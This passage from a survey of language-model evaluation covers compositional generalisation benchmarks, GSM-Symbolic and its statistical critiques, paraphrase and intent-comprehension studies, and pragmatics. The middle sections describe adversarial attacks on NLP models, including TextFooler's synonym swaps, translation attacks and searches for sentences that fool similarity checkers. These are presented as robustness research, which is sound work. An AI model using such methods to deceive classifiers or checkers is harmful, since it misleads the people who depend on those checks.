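"Turn left" was probably easier because the action LTURN also appeared in training for other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only for the command "jump" on its own. The random test didn't reveal this weakness because its commands closely resembled the training commands.

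COGS uses ordinary English sentences. The training set might include "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen trained networks to write logical forms for 24,155 examples and tested them on 21 kinds of new combination. The networks scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Part of this gap may be due to the notation of the logical forms, given the findings in *ReCOGS*.

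Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, measured how new the test combinations are. Their test, CFQ, has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A set of rules produces each question together with a logical form and a database query. The rules are the "atoms", and combinations of rules are the "compounds". If p_k is how often item k occurs in training, as a share of the total, and q_k is its share in the test, the divergence between the two sets is

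D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

The divergence D is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues kept the atoms' divergence at about 0.02 or less and raised the compounds' divergence to about 0.7. They set α to 0.1 for the compounds, so that D depended mainly on whether a combination appeared in training at all, rather than how often. All three network designs they tested did worse as the compounds' divergence rose.

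Specialised methods now do very well on these tests. The model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scores 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars, though it is given SCAN's rules. In the same paper, standard transformers trained directly on SCAN still fail on longer sequences and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many near-perfect methods need extra training data, or changes to the network that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale. Work on SCAN and COGS continues, for example in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026).

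A general-purpose chatbot's score on SCAN would be hard to interpret. The test depends on "jump" appearing only on its own in the model's training data, and nobody can ensure that for a model trained on much of the internet, which may include SCAN itself. *CompoST* (2025) therefore tests whether large language models can interpret complex database questions from their parts.

### Exact answers, unnatural sentences

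Templates and grammars give exact answers because each phrase has one fixed meaning, but this also makes the language narrow. Keysers and colleagues gave every person and film a unique name and avoided sentences with more than one reading. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to match how people use words like "behind", so they defined such words by the camera's direction. A model could do well on these questions and still misinterpret a customer who writes "the other one, behind that".

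A formally correct sentence can also be odd. Keysers and colleagues had to filter out questions like "Was Strange Days directed by a female person whose gender is female?" Kim and Linzen's grammar covers sentence types that make up an estimated 70% to 80% of natural English, but it also produces "A muffin was blessed".

Johnson and colleagues varied the wording by using synonyms and asking online workers to reword their templates. This makes the text more natural, but someone then has to check that each rewording still matches the program.

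### Redrawing the numbers in school mathematics

GSM-Symbolic starts from questions that people wrote, so its language is more natural. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a set called NoOp by adding remarks meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185.

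The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | With an added remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. They also suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into that data.

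However, changing the numbers also changes the problem itself. Replacing 12 + 13 with 87 + 48 changes the answer and adds two carries. In the earlier notation, the numbers are part of s, what the question is about, while the name is part of n, the nuisance factors, so changing only the names is a cleaner test of whether a model relies on surface form. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, average accuracy stayed much closer to the original score than when they changed the numbers.

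### Sampling noise

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that accuracy varied between the 50 versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst version was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that chance alone would produce gaps this large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is

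√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points.

Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it every time, so any variation shows weakness. They found that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed a problem it had originally solved when only the names were changed. The calculation about chance doesn't explain these failures, because it assumes that the model sometimes fails. But it does show that the spread of scores isn't evidence of any further problem.

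Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy fell by 5.9 points on the new versions, but this could be due to chance, because a score of 88% on only 100 original problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did better. Two of these four results are doubtful, because Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same published average and spread on the new versions as their instruction-tuned variants, even though their scores on the originals differ. Someone may have copied the figures from one row to the other.

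Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight showed a significant change, before correction for testing 20 models at once. That is more than the one false alarm expected by chance, but it doesn't support a claim about language models in general. The other 12 models may still have had small drops, which are hard to detect with 100 original problems.

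### Harder numbers

The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. In the example that Mirzadeh and colleagues use to explain their method, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three sums in this problem right. When they replaced numbers of about the original size with the template's numbers, the estimate fell from 86.6% to 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 99.0% to 98.2% for Llama3-8b-instruct. Phi-3.5-mini's decrease is close to its overall drop, although it comes from a single template.

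Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole set. After they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble calculating rather than understanding the problem.

Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the drops in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of Gemma2-9b-it's calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a typical problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for only about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop. Długosz and colleagues likewise found that number size didn't explain the drops for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. Both drops disappeared when they changed the format of the worked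 examples in the prompt. They conclude that these two models were probably repeating patterns from their training data, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

### Remarks that may not be irrelevant

Sampling noise can't explain the much larger drops on NoOp, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for every model. The dispute is over whether the added remarks are irrelevant. As Grice argued, listeners assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, so a pupil who reads that some of the fruit is unusually small might reasonably think the teacher wants it left out.

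*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer, and found only 117 to be irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

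This is good evidence that newer models don't show the original drops when given clearly irrelevant remarks. It is weaker evidence about why the 2024 models failed, because some of the original remarks were hard to misread. One problem asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview still took 10% off.

The filter may also favour the models. GPT-5.5 might tend to label as ambiguous the kind of remarks that mislead language models, which would remove the hardest cases. A second AI judge kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but that judge was also a language model. It would be better to give all 945 problems to people and keep those on which nearly everyone gives the intended answer.

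## Rewording a request without changing its meaning

A program can compute the exact answer to each question in a test, but most of what people type has no such program. A tester can instead take a request that someone wrote, such as "Book me a taxi to the airport for 6 a.m. tomorrow", and reword it without changing its intent. If the model handles one version correctly and another incorrectly, the wording may be the cause. This only works if the versions mean the same thing, so the tester has to check that they do.

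### When two texts mean the same

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words but give the same advice.

Many pairs of wordings are equivalent only in context. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" unless the speaker belongs to a sports club. Someone with one pet can say "My dog is sick" instead of "My chihuahua is sick", but "I dislike dogs" can't replace "I dislike chihuahuas", because the speaker may like other dogs.

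In a test, the original and reworded texts need to have the same correct answer, and keeping the meaning the same doesn't always ensure that. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but can change its correct label.

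### Four ways to make rewordings

The oldest automatic method replaces single words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced a well-known version, TextFooler, and tested it on classifiers of film reviews and other texts. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classifier's answer and swaps them for supposed synonyms until the answer changes. It chooses them from words with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model.

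Embeddings mostly reflect the contexts in which words appear. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) points out that "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. Word substitution also covers only a small part of how people rephrase. It can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller".

People can write the rewordings themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked people to fool a classifier by replacing words in a text without changing its meaning, and they often succeeded. Their texts were no more natural than the best algorithms' texts and preserved the sentiment no better, but people found them with far less computation.

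A translation chain translates a sentence into one or more other languages and then back. Each language orders and divides up ideas differently, so the sentence usually comes back with different words and structure.

Finally, a tester can ask a language model to rewrite the text. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to write five paraphrases of each of 53,966 benchmark questions, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid negations. The model refused only 31 questions, mostly because of explicit content. This method is practical for whole benchmarks, but a person or another model then has to check about 270,000 paraphrases.

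### Translation attacks that changed the source

Researchers who attack translation software look for small changes to a sentence that ruin its translation. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) object that many such attacks also change the meaning of the original sentence. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation should change too.

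They therefore measure the damage on both sides. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let q be the quality of the translation before the attack and q′ its quality afterwards, both measured against a human translation. The relative damage to the translation is

d_tgt = (q − q′) / q,

or 0 if the translation improved. The attack's success is s_src + d_tgt. A sum above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged the source. If quality falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, d_tgt is 0.5. The attack scores 1.4 if the altered source has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, but only 0.9 if the similarity is 0.4.

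Michel and colleagues changed up to three words per sentence in three ways. The table shows the averages for a network that translates French into English.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten words with the closest embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

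Without restrictions, the attack damaged the source sentence about as much as its translation. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into a sentence that begins with "construisant" ("building"). When restricted to words with close embeddings, the attack still produced "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Only letter swaps, such as "Puorquoi", consistently scored above 1 across languages and networks.

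The similarity scores come from chrF, which automatically compares short runs of letters. To choose a measure, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). The correlation with these ratings was 0.586 for chrF and 0.415 for BLEU, which compares whole words. Even so, chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Because it compares letters, it also gives an advantage to changes that only swap letters. For Czech and German, a measure that recognises synonyms gave higher similarity scores to the replacements with close embeddings.

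Sentences whose meaning has changed also make poor training data. When the researchers trained the French network only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on ordinary sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4, probably because the human translations no longer matched the altered sentences. Training on sentences with swapped letters left the score almost unchanged, at 55.6, and made the network more resistant to such swaps.

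### Published attacks under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues re-examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another program that swaps synonyms. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable score. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then changed its label from positive to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new wording.

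TextFooler's original evaluation, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, was more favourable. People's labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for pairs of sentences. Both results can be right, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be positive. Agreement on labels is the more relevant measure for a test of sentiment, but it varies by task. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

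Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's checks stricter. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. They raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 for single words, required 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attacks that succeeded, before (%) | Attacks that succeeded, after (%) |
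|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

A sentence threshold of 0.98 allows only very slight changes, so it also rejects many good rewordings. The fall in success therefore doesn't mean that most of the earlier successes were invalid. The results show that BERT resists careful synonym swaps fairly well, but Morris and colleagues leave open how it would handle freer paraphrases that keep the meaning.

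Their comparison also showed that TextFooler had reported higher success than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse synonyms. With the same checks on both, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% when both used TextFooler's loose rules).

### Fooling the checker

Most attacks use a second model to check whether a rewording keeps the original meaning, but that model can make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes a program that searches for these mistakes. It replaces at least three words with their antonyms and looks for altered sentences that the checker still rates as similar to the original. In one film review, the program changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the checker accepted the result.

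Researchers count it as a failure when an ordinary attack produces a sentence like this and the classifier changes its answer, but the classifier may be right and the checker wrong. In an example from Morris, an attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another correctly switched its answer to "contradiction".

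Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into one vector and compares the vectors, with BERTScore, which compares the sentences word by word. BERTScore matches people's judgments of translation quality more closely, but it was easier to fool in all nine of Morris's comparisons. Doing well on ordinary sentences therefore doesn't show that a checker will withstand a search for sentences that fool it.

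A search can favour the rare cases that the checker gets wrong, as with generated pictures that lack the labelled object. Long texts make this worse because swapping one word in a long paragraph barely changes the paragraph's vector. TextFooler dealt with this by comparing only the 15 words around each change.

At the same threshold, Morris found ordinary adversarial examples more than twice as often as examples that fooled the checker, and concluded that most published examples may be real failures. This is only indirect evidence, because the two searches work differently and antonyms are only one way to change meaning.

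### Small changes in average scores, larger changes in answers

Researchers now test general-purpose language models by rewriting questions instead of swapping words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and each had to pass three checks. First, it could share no more than 80% of its words with the original. Second, GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that both questions asked for exactly the same information. Third, a separate model had to find that each question implied the other. People checked about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the benchmark.

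The table gives percent accuracy on the original wording, followed by the average over all wordings. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and the other two benchmarks contain math problems.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 76.3 → 73.7 | 94.0 → 89.7 | 94.4 → 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 17.4 | 56.6 → 55.8 | 94.0 → 89.2 | 79.2 → 78.3 |
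| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2 → 4.0 | 65.2 → 61.3 | 94.2 → 88.9 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 → 1.0 | 30.9 → 28.8 | 84.9 → 80.0 | 49.2 → 52.4 |

All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on reworded GSM8K problems. The original wording may have been in their training data, or the new wording may be harder. Faulty rewordings could also explain part of the drop, since the human check doesn't rule out that a few percent of them are faulty. When Faghih and colleagues took each model's most common answer over all wordings of a problem, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 93.6%, close to its 94.0% on the original problems. This suggests that a few bad or difficult wordings per problem cause most of the loss.

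Individual answers changed more than the averages. Up to 23% of questions got a different result on the original wording than on most of the wordings, and up to 47% got conflicting results across the wordings. These figures include more than switches between right and wrong, because a model can decline to answer on SimpleQA, and moving from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a change. GPT-3.5 changed on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but at most 15.9% can have switched between right and not right, since it was right on 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote.

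### The worst of twenty wordings

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects because it scores the worst and best wording of each problem. It tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. A language model produced rewordings of 32 types, such as a polite request or a problem set in an artist's studio. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. A third marked the tested models' answers.

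The worst-case score is the percentage of problems the model solves in every wording, and the best-case score is the percentage it solves in at least one. The table gives four models' scores on GSM8K.

| Model | Worst case | Original wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |

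The gap between worst and best case averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks. Occasional mistakes could produce a similar gap without extreme sensitivity to wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 wordings has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of solving all of them, which is close to Phi-4's worst-case score. Someone who guesses at random on each of 20 wordings of a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once, so the best case is weak evidence of hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions.

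Thakur and colleagues tried to rule out chance by having each model always choose its most probable next word, so that the same prompt gives the same answer. But any edit to the prompt can still change the course of a long calculation. Changing only the spacing, which carries no meaning in these problems, made 11.7% of the correct answers wrong, and this is a useful baseline. Telling the problem as a story made 27.9% wrong, and splitting it into a series of questions made 48.9% wrong, so some kinds of rewording do far more harm than a trivial edit.

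The models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most harm (the average rank correlation was 0.77). Thakur and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the rewording, not the model. But faulty rewordings would produce the same agreement, because a problem with missing information is hard for every model. The shortened text they print for their example of a split-up problem, about the thickness of four books, contains the questions but not the thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full text also leaves out the thicknesses.

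No human checked the rewordings or the marking. When other language models filled the three supporting roles, the share of problems on which a correct answer became wrong after rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the measured size of the effect.

Another of their findings is that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This follows almost automatically from the scoring. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points but lose up to 95. If rewording breaks a share a of right answers and repairs a share b of wrong ones, the net loss from a starting accuracy r is

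a·r − b·(1 − r) = (a + b)·r − b,

which rises in a straight line with r, even if all models are equally sensitive.

### Choosing and marking several wordings

The worst-case score also falls as testers add wordings, so two such scores are comparable only if they use the same number and kinds of wordings. An average doesn't have this problem, and it is the better estimate of what users will experience if the tested wordings resemble theirs. But testing too few wordings can hide instability. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, the full set of rewordings changed the result on 67.2% of problems. One randomly chosen rewording revealed 30% of those, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

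With multiple-choice questions, testers also have to treat all the options alike when rewording them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores models over several wordings of the answer options. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model's score in English rose only from 41.2% to about 42%. When the researchers reworded only the correct option, the score rose to between 68.4% and 75.4%, probably because that option had more chances to match a phrase to which the model assigns a high probability.

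Marking can also make a model seem sensitive to wording. If a program accepts only "B" and one prompt leads the model to write out the full answer, a correct reply counts as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares this rigid marking with marking by a language model, using 12 prompt templates. For four open models, the rank correlation between prompts was 0.31 with rigid marking and 0.92 with a language model as judge, so much of the apparent change in the models' ranking came from the marking.

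Rewording instructions can also change the choices of language models that act as judges. In a small test for *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave judges the same ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response with both sets on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Choosing between two responses is harder than checking a number, so a judge may be more consistent on mathematics. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines which features of the instructions matter, such as how they describe the judge's role.

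### Separating intent from wording

All these scores measure whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. A model that ignored its users completely would pass that test. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) also tests whether answers change when the intent changes.

Some researchers treat intent as a hidden variable behind each prompt. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so they compare distributions of answers rather than single answers. By their definition, a model understands intent if it gives the same distribution for prompts with the same intent (consistency) and different distributions for prompts with different intents (sensitivity). A looser version compares only the part of the answer that matters, so "three" and "3" count as the same.

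To measure this, they split the variance of a model's numerical answers into three parts. Let v be the answer, I the intent and p the prompt. Then

IS = Var( E[v | I] ) / Var(v)

AS = E[ Var( E[v | p] | I ) ] / Var(v)

MU = E[ Var(v | p) ] / Var(v).

The variance in a model's answers has three shares, which add up to 1. Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share from differences between the average answers for different intents. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share from differences between answers to different wordings of the same intent. Model uncertainty (MU) is the share from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

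Suppose people ask a model how many minutes a taxi takes to each of two airports. Asking about each airport is a separate intent, and each intent has two wordings. The model's average answers to the two wordings are 10 and 14 for the nearer airport, and 30 and 34 for the farther one. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4.

1. The average is 12 for the nearer airport and 32 for the farther one. Both are 10 away from the overall average of 22, so the variance between intents is 10² = 100.
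2. Each wording's average is 2 away from the average for its airport, so the variance between wordings is 2² = 4.
3. The variance within each prompt is 4, which makes the total 108.
4. IS is 100/108 = 0.926. AS and MU are each 4/108 = 0.037.

Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into two summary measures. The meaningful variability share (MVS) leaves out the variation within prompts:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS) = 0.926 / 0.963 = 0.962.

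The intent comprehension index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, which is high only if both are high:

ICI = 2 · MVS · IS / (MVS + IS) ≈ 0.94.

To see why MVS isn't enough, suppose the averages stay the same but the variance within each prompt rises from 4 to 400. MVS is still 0.962, although a single answer is now weak evidence of which airport the user meant. IS falls to 0.198 and ICI to 0.33.

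In practice, each prompt's average comes from a limited number of answers. If a prompt gets 25 answers and their variance is 4, chance adds 4/25 = 0.16 to the variance between the prompts' averages, which would make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a statistical model that estimates the three variances together.

### Five models and 1.8 million answers

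The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question has a blank, and the word or phrase that fills it sets the intent. For example, one question asks how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of [blank], which can be filled with activities such as "walking", "running" and "reading".

The researchers describe the design as 24 tasks with 12 intents each, 10 rewordings and 25 responses per prompt. According to an appendix, there were 24 tasks for each of the five topics, or 120 in all. That would give 360,000 responses per model (120 × 12 × 10 × 25), which is close to the number collected, about 354,000 per model and 1.77 million in total.

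GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two languages, at least one of them Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and back into English. It then checked whether the meaning and the speaker's perspective had stayed the same. From 500 candidates per question, the researchers chose the 10 whose embeddings differed most from one another.

Two people each checked 200 rewordings. One judged that 95% kept the intent, the other judged that 91% did, and both approved 87.5%. Even a few faulty rewordings can matter, because variance depends on squared differences. In the taxi example, suppose one of ten wordings accidentally refers to the round trip, which raises the average answer for that wording by 20 minutes. This adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36 to the variance between wordings and raises AS from 0.037 to about 0.28. Choosing the most dissimilar candidates also makes the final ten more likely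 to include one whose meaning has changed.

Kunievsky and Evans tested three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and two Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion, all from 2024 and 2025. Intent explained about 20% of the variance in the answers of the two small Llama models and about 50% in those of the three larger models. The small models' answers varied mostly from one attempt to the next.

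The larger models also reacted more to wording and had a lower MVS. As in the example with a variance of 400, the small models' high MVS doesn't mean better understanding, because their answers hardly depended on the prompt. The larger models had a higher ICI, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama was only slightly ahead of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. These two models also differ in training, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

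Three questions from the paper show how different the results can be.

| Question | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at different times (Llama 3B) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Daily waiting time for different services (Llama 70B) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours a city's social planning department spends on different tasks | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

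In the last example, some wordings of the question about organising events led to estimates of around 40 hours a month, and others to more than 100. The model may have reacted to style, or some wordings may have suggested one employee's hours instead of the whole department's.

The estimated share for intent, averaged over the five models, was fairly stable, at between 0.38 and 0.39 whether the researchers used 5 or 25 responses per prompt. The share for wording is less certain. It was 0.157 in that check but 0.266 in another that also assumed normally distributed answers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

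### What a high index can hide

A model can score well by being consistently wrong. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which might answer every question about 2023 with the same outdated figures. A model would also have a high IS if it consistently got a difference backwards, for example by always saying that reading burns 600 kilocalories an hour and running burns 60. The researchers intend the index to complement accuracy, and show how to apply the same calculation to whether each answer is correct.

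IS also depends on which intents the tester chooses. If the farther airport in the example took 14 and 18 minutes instead of 30 and 34, the variance between intents would be 4 and IS would fall to 0.33, even though the model would be just as steady. Testers can use IS to compare models on the same questions, but not to directly compare a score on transport with one on finance.

The main experiment covered only numerical estimates. For answers without a natural scale, such as "approve" or "reject", the researchers replaced variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. In an appendix, they applied this to loan decisions on 12 invented applicants. The Gemma models' decisions depended mostly on the applicant, but the largest Llama model's decisions also depended noticeably on the wording of the instructions. The researchers did not test long written answers, reasoning models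 or agents that use tools.

A deeper problem is Kunievsky and Evans's remark that two prompts have the same intent if they reliably produce the same distribution of outputs from the model. Taken literally, this makes every model consistent by definition. If a model gave different answers to two phrasings of the taxi question, the phrasings would have different intents, and the difference would not count as a failure.

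The remark also equates intents that most people would consider different. In its example, one prompt asks for the result of a coin toss and the other asks whether a random number is positive, both to be answered with 1 or 0. These count as the same intent because both prompts should produce 1 half the time. In the notation used here, this confuses the underlying representation z with the correct answer y(z). Someone who asks how many days April has and someone who asks about June want to know different things, even though both answers are 30.

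The experiment avoids this circularity because the researchers fixed the intents before any tested model answered, and used translation and outside checks to decide which prompts counted as equivalent. Their formal definition likewise uses a separate mapping from prompts to intents. But that mapping gives every prompt exactly one intent, so it can't represent two people who type the same words and want different things.

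## When the same words carry different intentions

A tester can also keep the words fixed and change what the speaker means by them. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) gives the example of "Have you done your homework?" A father who sternly asks his daughter this while she is playing a game wants her to stop and do her homework. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question implies that she hasn't finished hers. A model that interprets both questions the same way has misunderstood at least one speaker.

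The model has to receive the context along with the question, because it can't distinguish two intentions if the inputs are identical. The surface form x has two parts, a context c and an utterance u. The tester holds u fixed and changes c so that the correct answer y(z) changes. This reverses the rewording tests, which detect models that are too sensitive to wording, and detects models that respond too little to changes in intent.

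### Implicature and ambiguity

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves". The reply means no, although it doesn't mention fingerprints.

An ambiguous sentence has more than one literal reading. "All the taxis didn't arrive" can mean that no taxi came or that only some did. Context can often show which reading the speaker intended.

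### What the speaker could have said instead

The rational speech act model is a mathematical version of Grice's idea that hearers consider why a speaker chose certain words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can refer to one of them by saying "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose the speaker says "blue".

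1. A literal listener considers only which objects the word fits. "Blue" fits two objects, so each gets a probability of 1/2. "Circle" fits only one, which gets a probability of 1.
2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to how likely it is to lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2.
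3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the object. If all objects were equally likely beforehand, the blue square now has a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and the blue circle 0.4.

The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Write s for the object, u for the word and P(s) for how likely the object was beforehand. The speaker and the pragmatic listener are then

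S₁(u | s) ∝ exp( log L₀(s | u) − cost(u) )

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s),

where L₀ is the literal listener. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) includes the cost so that speakers tend to avoid long or unusual phrases. In the example, every cost is 0.

Context can reverse the conclusion. If the earlier conversation made the blue circle three times as likely as the blue square, the weights for "blue" are 1/2 × 1 for the square and 1/3 × 3 for the circle, so the circle's probability is 2/3. The circle is also more likely, even with equal starting probabilities, if the listener knows that the speaker has never learned the word "circle", because "blue" is then the speaker's only word for the blue circle.

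The same reasoning explains why "some" often means "some but not all", since a speaker who meant "all" could have said so. But a listener can also reach the right conclusion without thinking about alternatives. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) points out that anyone who hears that a film is starting knows it isn't finishing, because of how films work. Tests of implicature have to allow for such background knowledge.

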